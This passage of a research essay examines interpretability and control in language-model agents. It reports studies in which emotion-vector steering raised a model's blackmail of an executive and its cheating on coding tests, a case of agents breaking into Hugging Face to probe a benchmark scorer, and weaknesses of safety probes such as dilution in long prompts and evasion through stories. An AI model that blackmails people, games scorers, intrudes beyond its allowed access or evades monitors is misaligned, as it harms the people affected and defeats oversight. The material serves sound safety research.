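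In a blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant that learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs; the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often for the results to be useful. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5 per cent of the typical size of the activations raised the rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting the same amount of the "calm" vector raised it to 66 per cent. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced the rate to zero. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, raising the amount of "desperate" added from −10 to +10 per cent increased the rate of cheating from about 5 to about 70 per cent.

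Stronger steering didn't always have a larger effect. Steering toward "angry" increased blackmail at low strengths, but at high strengths the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten with.

The vectors mostly follow the current context. The "calm" vector is inactive on a user's frantic message and becomes active when the assistant begins a measured reply. The values just before the reply correlate with its emotional content at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the values at the end of the user's message. Earlier text still has some influence. If a user writes that a marriage has been "really hard" lately rather than "really good", the "happy" vector stays less active in the later layers during an identical sentence about an anniversary party.

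Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a representation of a character's emotion that stays active whether or not the emotion is currently relevant. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which the character expressed the emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, its accuracy across 15 emotions ranged from 39 to 83 per cent. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

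The researchers conclude that if the model does maintain a lasting emotional state for a character, it either represents the state nonlinearly or stores it in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it. A probe on the current token would miss a state stored in earlier ones. The failed search therefore doesn't rule out a lasting state, but it gives no reason to think that the model maintains one.

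### Influence without control

The toy heater's output depends strongly on the outdoor temperature, which the heater does not control, and also on the set point and the error. If a researcher steers an unknown variable and behaviour changes, she may have altered the equivalent of any of these. A controlled variable differs in that the system resists changes to it, and Sonnet showed little sign of such resistance in these experiments. If it had been holding "calm" near a target, we would expect it to counteract a small push, as the heater counteracts cold weather. Blackmail rose from 22 to 66 per cent, which suggests that Sonnet didn't counteract the push, or did so too weakly to matter.

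The "desperate" vector sometimes looks more like an error signal. In one programming task, its activity rose as the model's solutions kept failing the tests and fell after a cheating solution passed. But in the blackmail test, it was also strongly active on an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his secret, so its activity can reflect someone else's trouble as well as the model's own lack of progress.

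A researcher could test for resistance directly by keeping the steering on, subtracting the added vector from the measured activations, and checking whether the model's own contribution shifts in the opposite direction. A return to normal after the steering stops would not show resistance, because a variable that follows the text will return to normal when the text does. A change in the average isn't enough either, since an unheated room has a different average temperature in summer than in winter but has no set point. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the training that turns a base model into an assistant made vectors such as "brooding" more active and "playful" less active, but this does not by itself show that the model holds them at a set point.

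A conversation may be a better place to look for emotional control than a single vector. Sonnet represents the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker along separate directions, which aren't tied to the user or the assistant. The direction for the other speaker also seems to include how the current speaker might react, and Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that "emotional regulation" circuits could exist. One could test for regulation with a simulated user who becomes more or less upset at random. If Claude's replies brought the user back to about the same level after changes in either direction, the user's emotion would be a good candidate for a controlled variable.

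### A motive inferred from transcripts

Researchers often have only records of what agents did and wrote. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and the research group Redwood Research investigated why the agents joined in. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that they seemed mainly to want to find out how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

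The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They continued anyway because, in their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Many had also concluded that their own task was impossible, so they saw no point in looking for a legitimate solution.

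This resembles the part of Powers's test that separates rival variables. Once the agents had a way to get the flag, "obtain the flag" and "pass the scorer" predicted different behaviour, and the agents did what "pass the scorer" predicted. But this separation was accidental, and nobody varied the scorer while holding everything else fixed.

The remaining evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, label the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, in task solutions or other agents' records in 89, in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66, and in helping other agents in 21. With three further categories included, agents had 3.7 motives on average, so the count of 97 alone is weak evidence of what mattered most. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose one main motive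 for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary with the same title by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), also gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason.

METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. About 5 per cent of the agents involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR found that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Even accurate labels would describe only what the agents wrote, and a transcript can omit a cause of behaviour. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Sonnet towards "desperate", it cheated more often, in some cases with no sign of desperation in its text. METR also reports that many agents had no clear account of how the intrusion would help them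 and acted on a broad hope of finding something useful.

Experiments could have settled some of this. Researchers could truthfully tell new agents that the scorer checks only the flag, then see whether they still investigate it. But about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model that METR could not query. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The news site The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine both the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. METR's work on this case mainly addresses the motives.

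Even if METR is right about the motive, the score wasn't a controlled variable in the strict sense. An agent's run ended when it submitted its work, so it never saw its score and couldn't correct it. The feared check on how agents had obtained the flag didn't exist in OpenAI's setup. At most, the agents were acting on an estimate of whether they would pass. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others, which doesn't fit an agent that controls only its own expected score.

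### Many controlled variables, or the wrong description

One reading of these cases is that a language model has many controlled variables, and the context determines which are active and what their targets are. McKenzie and colleagues compare Llama's recoveries to the way biological systems detect distractions and redirect attention. Context-dependent goals don't require language, since the maze network went for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. This reading would explain why nobody finds a permanent set point in the activations, because the text can supply a new one for each task.

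Under this reading, if the controlled variable can change whenever the behaviour does, any behaviour can be described as control of something. To make the idea testable, a researcher has to use the context to name the variable and its target before applying a disturbance, then predict the correction.

On the opposing reading, these models continue text, and "controlled variable" is the wrong description of their behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the emotion vectors as part of the machinery for predicting what characters will say and do, which explains why the vectors follow the local context. Llama's restarts also fit this reading, because people who notice they have wandered off the subject often write "wait" and begin again.

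These readings overlap, since a model that imitates people correcting themselves may also control something. It does if its actions oppose the disturbance, however it learned them. The readings make different predictions when the likely continuation of the text would increase the error, as in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's division task, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's splits grew more and more uneven. A researcher could start a current model on a similar sequence and check whether its splits become more even again.

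It is reasonable to hypothesise that a model controls the topic of its answer, though the control looks unreliable. Even without steering, Llama explicitly restarted after an off-topic opening in at most 13.5 per cent of cases, and nobody knows how often it returned to the topic without saying so. The emotion vectors are better described as causes of behaviour than as controlled variables, because the model barely resisted changes to them. The ExploitGym agents clearly pursued something across many obstacles, but we can't tell from the record whether they were pursuing a passing score or had a general tendency to investigate whatever blocked them.

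An agent may control some variables consistently and others only under certain prompts. A coding agent might fix failing tests in every project but resist changes to its permissions only when the prompt mentions them. A researcher would have to disturb each variable separately, under different prompts, before treating either one as controlled.

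## How well methods validated on constructed models hold elsewhere

The most direct test of transfer would be to validate a method on a toy controller and then score it on a language-model agent. Several studies test smaller changes. They vary how a known network was made, how a model acquired a trait, or how much text a model reads, and measure how much a method's score changes.

### Transformers built around a known program

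Some methods search a network for a circuit, the set of parts that carry out one computation. Researchers can check such a method only on a network whose circuit they already know. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, builds such networks. A researcher writes a program in RASP, a small language for operations on sequences, and Tracr converts the program into the weights of a transformer that runs it.

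Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *INTERPBENCH* that transformers compiled with Tracr are very different from trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. A method could do well on them partly because they contain little besides the mechanism it is looking for. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to follow Tracr's programs.

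Suppose a program computes $3x + 2$ by first computing $v = 3x$ and then $v + 2$. In interchange intervention training, a researcher assigns $v$ to one component of the network. She runs the program on $x = 1$ but replaces $v$ with its value for $x = 4$, which changes the output from 5 to 14. She then makes the same swap in the assigned component and trains the network to output 14 too.

A network can pass this test even if part of its computation lies outside the intended circuit. For example, it might contain two more components, one that adds $x$ to the output and one that subtracts it. They cancel in every normal run and whenever she swaps $v$, so the network passes. But if she swaps only the component that adds $x$, the output changes from 5 to 8. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained to pass it often had such effects. Their stricter version of the training also swaps the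 components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output.

InterpBench, a collection by Gupta and colleagues, has 86 networks. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had described in GPT-2. The published comparison of methods uses only 16 of the networks, because Gupta and colleagues added most of the others later.

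### A ranking that may depend on the training

Each method in the comparison ranked a network's connections by how likely they were to belong to the circuit. ACDC intervenes on the connections and observes the output. Subnetwork probing uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, to learn which parts it can mask. The two had scored about equally in earlier tests on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. ACDC was clearly better on the 16 networks, where a randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time.

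Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, did poorly. A variant that averages the gradients at several points between two inputs did about as well as ACDC. Gupta and colleagues treat the variant and ACDC as equally good, but with only 16 networks, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they are.

The researchers found very small gradients in the networks. They suspect this came from training every network until it passed 100 per cent of the swaps, and that the small gradients may explain why two of the gradient methods did badly. If so, the ranking of methods partly reflects how they trained the networks, and could change on a language model trained differently.

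InterpBench offers two pieces of evidence that its networks are realistic. First, in the example it shows, the weights have nearly the same distribution as those of a network trained normally on the same task, while the weights of Tracr's network don't. Second, when everything that ACDC rejected was removed from all three kinds of network, the effect on accuracy across 11 tasks was closer to that in normally trained networks for InterpBench's networks than for Tracr's. This supports the claim that InterpBench is more realistic than Tracr, but the normally trained networks were also small and each performed a single task. Similar weights also don't show that two networks compute in similar ways.

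Even when a network's program is known, the correct description of its circuit can depend on which variables the researcher uses. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, compiled Tracr programs that detect an A followed by a B. With Tracr's full set of internal variables, one of which records whether the pattern has occurred, a simple sum predicts the detector perfectly. With only the variables for the current and previous tokens, a sum explains about half the variance, and the prediction becomes perfect only when Erramilli adds products of pairs of variables. A researcher could therefore correctly describe the same circuit as a simple sum or as an interaction, and in a trained network she doesn't have Tracr's list of variables to choose from.

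### Narrow training leaves a trail

Constructed language models usually get their known trait from narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on text about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this training makes the trait unusually easy to find. They examined 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained to treat false claims as true, some to give harmful advice, and some to play a game with a secret word. One had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

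Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the samples. They then turned these averages into words and also used them to steer the fine-tuned model as it answered ordinary questions. When they steered the cat model this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started to write about cats and coffee.

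They gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model's training had been about. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Identified the broad subject (2 or more) | Got most details right (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
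| No activation differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences clearly helped, but mostly to identify the subject of the training. For example, an agent could report that a model was trained on cake baking without having found the false belief about cakes.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing "cakes" all the time, even at the start of a text about something else. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with those of the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning text in all three models and improved predictions of ordinary text in two, as one would expect if the direction was a side effect of narrow training. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much overall that its result was hard to interpret.

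The broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace of this sort. A method can therefore score well on model organisms by detecting a constant background signal, but detect nothing in an assistant trained on thousands of subjects. The toy heater is an extreme case of this problem because all its training concerned one temperature.

### The same quirk, trained in different ways

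Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much a score depends on how researchers train a quirk into a model. They used seven methods to train each of three harmless quirks into two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Six of the methods further trained a finished model on example conversations, on documents that contained the quirk, or on pairs of better and worse answers, with or without unrelated text mixed in. The seventh, which they call integrated, repeated a stage of the model's original training with the quirk included in the data.

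A quirk such as mentioning submarines is easier to detect when a model shows it more often, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. All but a few stayed within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. The researchers then looked for the quirks using four methods that read or change activations, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

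The scores still varied widely, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to find differed from quirk to quirk. The integrated version was almost always among the hardest for oracles and steering. Training on different data for the same quirk also changed the scores. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, though the researchers tested this only on the cake models, whose quirk was hard to find anyway.

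Distillation, in which a student model learns from the answers of a teacher that already has the quirk, had an even larger effect. Oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in directly trained models and 16.3 per cent in distilled ones. When the teacher had been trained on pairs of better and worse answers, the rate for its students fell to 5.6 per cent. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the student does not pick up the odd style of the original fine-tuning data because the quirk appears only among its teacher's ordinary answers.

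The expected success rate of an oracle at finding a quirk might therefore be about two in five if it was tested only on directly trained models, or one in six if it was tested on distilled ones. Neither figure predicts how often it would find a trait that arose by accident. Distilled models are harder to examine, but that alone doesn't make them more realistic, since accidental traits don't usually come from a teacher model that already has them. The integrated version is arguably more realistic, although researchers still planted the quirk on purpose.

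The two studies got conflicting results from mixing unrelated documents into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated document for every ten on the subject greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts, their agent's average score was no longer above 2. Szablewski and colleagues also used equal amounts, but in eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing lowered the score twice, raised it twice and hardly changed it four times. The two teams detected the quirk in different ways and trained some models differently, and either difference could explain the conflict. For now, researchers can't assume that a model organism trained on mixed data is a harder test.

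Both studies also rely heavily on comparing the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning, and most of the best results in the later study required this comparison. The developer of a coding agent has earlier versions of the model, but the difference between two versions reflects everything the model learned in between, and a target the agent acquired may be a small part of that.

### Probes that met longer text

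Changing the input can matter as much as changing the model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested the probes on attack requests hidden in prompts filled with computer code, up to a million tokens long. To check for false alarms, they also tested the probes on ordinary coding requests padded in the same way.

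| How the probe combines its token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (linear probe) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention probe) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest token | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest token, more heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
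| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The linear probe went from missing about one attack in seven to missing nearly all of them, although the model and the concept were the same. It gives each token a score and averages the scores:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$, $w$ holds the probe's weights and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose the 200 tokens of an attack request score +5 each and everything else scores −1. With 200 other tokens in the prompt, the average is +2, and the probe raises the alarm. With 900,000 other tokens, the average is almost exactly −1.

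The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but the irrelevant text in long prompts still outweighed the request. Training the probe on long prompts solved the problem at 22 times the cost. Their activations don't fit in the training chips' memory, so the software has to keep moving data in and out.

Taking the highest score instead of an average prevents dilution, but it makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts because any single token can trigger one. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, the probe would wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 59 per cent of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

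The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens, then uses the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, while a request of a few dozen tokens can still fill a whole run. This design and the best one from an automated search by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests programs, performed almost as well as the probe trained on long prompts, though neither was trained on any. The researchers compared designs on the same tests they report, so the selected design's results may be slightly inflated.

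Neither solution covered other changes to the input. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attack requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42.5 per cent of them, and the probe trained on long prompts missed 35.5 per cent. Averaging over a coding agent's whole run would also dilute a probe's signal for a brief event, such as a decision to edit a file outside the project folder.

### When a simpler version stops matching the network

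In the Gemini study, a probe failed on new inputs. A researcher's explanation of a network can also fail on new inputs, even when it was derived from that same network. Researchers often simplify a network's activations by keeping only the few dimensions along which they vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network simplified this way matches the original's behavior on new inputs.

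"Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models" studies small transformers trained to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The second layer's attention uses vectors to find the matching bracket, and the paper simplifies the network by reducing these vectors to four dimensions. On sequences with familiar structures, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new structures, the original still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified network often disagreed with it, so someone who trusted the simplification would have expected the original to make errors that it did not make.

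A different simplification led to the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues put all the attention on the bracket that had received the most. When brackets were nested deeper than in training, the original network was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. The simplification therefore made the network look more reliable than it was.

Simplified versions of larger networks trained to predict Java code matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but just as well on Java with deeper brackets. When the researchers simplified one attention head that helped to copy names from earlier in the code, the network kept its original prediction for repeated words 75 per cent of the time in Java and as little as 61 per cent in other languages.

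Friedman and colleagues think their simplifications kept the strongest features and lost weaker ones that matter mainly in unfamiliar cases. All their networks were small, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown. A researcher who has explained a toy heater controller using targets between 15 and 25 °C should check that her explanation also predicts what the network does at 30 °C before she relies on it anywhere else.

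### Putting the estimate into a loop

Another way to test a probe is to act on its output. Erramilli trained a small transformer on text generated by two independent hidden processes, so the correct belief about each process was known exactly at every token. A separate controller then steered the transformer to bring its belief about the first process to a chosen value. At each step, the controller received an estimate of that belief, compared it with the target and set the size of the edit.

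Erramilli kept the transformer and the controller fixed and tried ten ways of estimating the belief. Worse estimates gave worse control, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between estimation error and control error. This is largely to be expected, because if an estimate is always 2 units too high, a controller that brings the estimate to 5 leaves the belief at 3. Erramilli calls the test a necessary sanity check. It is a modest one, since it used one small model and mostly deliberate errors.

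A linear probe sometimes led to slightly better control than the mathematically correct belief did. Erramilli attributes this to the edits acting on the transformer's own representation, which the probe follows more closely than the correct belief does. The most accurate estimate of the outside world may therefore not be the best one for steering a model.

He also tried an estimate that mixed the two beliefs, together with an edit that pushed on both. The squared error for the first belief fell from 25.0 without control to 4.8, close to the 3.6 he achieved with the correct belief. But the unwanted movement of the second belief roughly doubled, from 0.037 to 0.079, which he would have missed if he had checked only the first.

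In these tests, the researcher builds the control loop around the transformer, whereas the toy heater is itself the controller. The experiment therefore shows how to judge a probe by its use, but gives little evidence about whether a probe can find a target that a model already pursues.

### Where researchers should test first

Gupta and colleagues argue for starting with networks whose workings researchers already know. Circuits found by hand in language models are incomplete, so a method's result may differ from one of them and still be right, whereas in a constructed network any difference is the method's error. Erramilli takes a similar view but treats the known network as the first of several steps. He moves from exact beliefs to compiled programs, then to GPT-2, where earlier work suggests what to look for, and finally to Qwen-2.5-7B, where he can check only behaviour.

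The usual objection to constructed systems is that a method can do well on them by exploiting how they were built. The readable traces in model organisms are the clearest example, and Szablewski and colleagues conclude that their results cast "substantial doubt" on current model organisms as stand-ins for real models. Still, both they and Minder and colleagues want to improve model organisms rather than abandon them. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the trait, while Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models that were trained in several ways but show the trait equally strongly. These measures make it harder for a method to do well by luck. They can't show that any of the models resembles one that acquired its trait by accident, because nobody has a set of such models with known answers.

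In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) prefer to test interpretability methods on ordinary language models, by whether the methods help to control the models. They chose ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and snow, and wrote 210 open-ended prompts that could lead to any of them. If a method labels a feature "coffee", strengthening that feature should make the model write about coffee while keeping its answer coherent.

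One study used four models with up to 8 billion parameters to test sparse autoencoders, linear probes and two "lenses", which translate activations into words from the model's vocabulary. The lenses did best on simple topics, but no method worked consistently across topics and models. Intervening with these methods often made the text less coherent, and simply asking the model to mention the topic worked better.

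That comparison is fair if the goal is to get a model to write about coffee. It is less informative if the goal is to find an unknown target, because nobody can prompt for a target they haven't thought of. Erramilli adds that a direction can steer behaviour without representing the concept it seems to stand for, so successful control doesn't prove that an explanation is right.

The Gemini study is stronger support for practical tests. Probes that looked adequate on short prompts failed on long ones, which a benchmark of only short prompts would not have shown. But the researchers could measure this failure because experts had labelled which requests were attacks. Nobody can supply such labels for a coding agent's unstated target, which is the main reason to keep using constructed systems despite their flaws.

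### Whether failure on a toy predicts failure on an agent

Gupta and colleagues claim that a method that can't find accurate circuits in InterpBench won't give faithful results in the most capable language models. Bhalla and colleagues reason similarly, describing their simple topics as a kind of upper bound on how well a method works. This inference holds only if the small network is easier than a language model in every way that matters to the method. It is appealing because a network with one small task seems easier to understand.

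An additive map gives each part of a network a fixed effect and predicts the result of changing several parts by adding their effects. As a counterexample, Erramilli built an artificial system with 64 parts, in which some effects appeared only when two parts changed together. Additive methods explained less than half the variance in new tests on this system, even with plenty of data. But a calibrated additive map explained 98.3 per cent of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B's tendency to refuse requests, and terms for pairs of parts brought no detectable improvement.

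GPT-2 fell in between. In one task, removing the attention heads that usually write the correct name lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.46, and removing their backups lowered it by 0.35. Removing both sets lowered it by 1.87, more than twice the sum. The additive map explained 75 per cent of the variance in new tests on this task, and adding interaction terms raised this to 91 per cent. Rejecting additive maps because of the results on the artificial system would have meant giving up a method that works well for at least one behaviour of the largest model tested. How well the additive map worked depended on how strongly the parts interacted, which was hard to predict from the size of the network.

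Edge attribution patching could fail on InterpBench's networks and still work on a normally trained model, if the networks' small gradients result from training each one to pass every swap. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because their networks have too few features to suit that method. On the toy heater, a probe may fail only because good control keeps the temperature nearly constant.

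Results from a toy controller sometimes carry over to language-model agents. Suppose a researcher averages a probe's score for "window open" over a toy heater controller's whole run. A window that is open for one minute affects a tenth of a ten-minute run but only about a ten-thousandth of a week-long one, so the average will not reveal it in the longer run. Because averaging causes this failure, she can expect it in a coding agent that works for hours too.

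A researcher whose probe fails on the heater should therefore look for the cause before giving up on the probe. She can disconnect the network from the room so that the temperature varies, train the network on more quantities, or stop training earlier. If one of these changes makes the probe work, she knows which problem to look for in the agent. If the probe still fails after she has ruled out everything peculiar to the heater, the probe itself is more likely at fault, and she has better reason to expect it to fail on the agent too.
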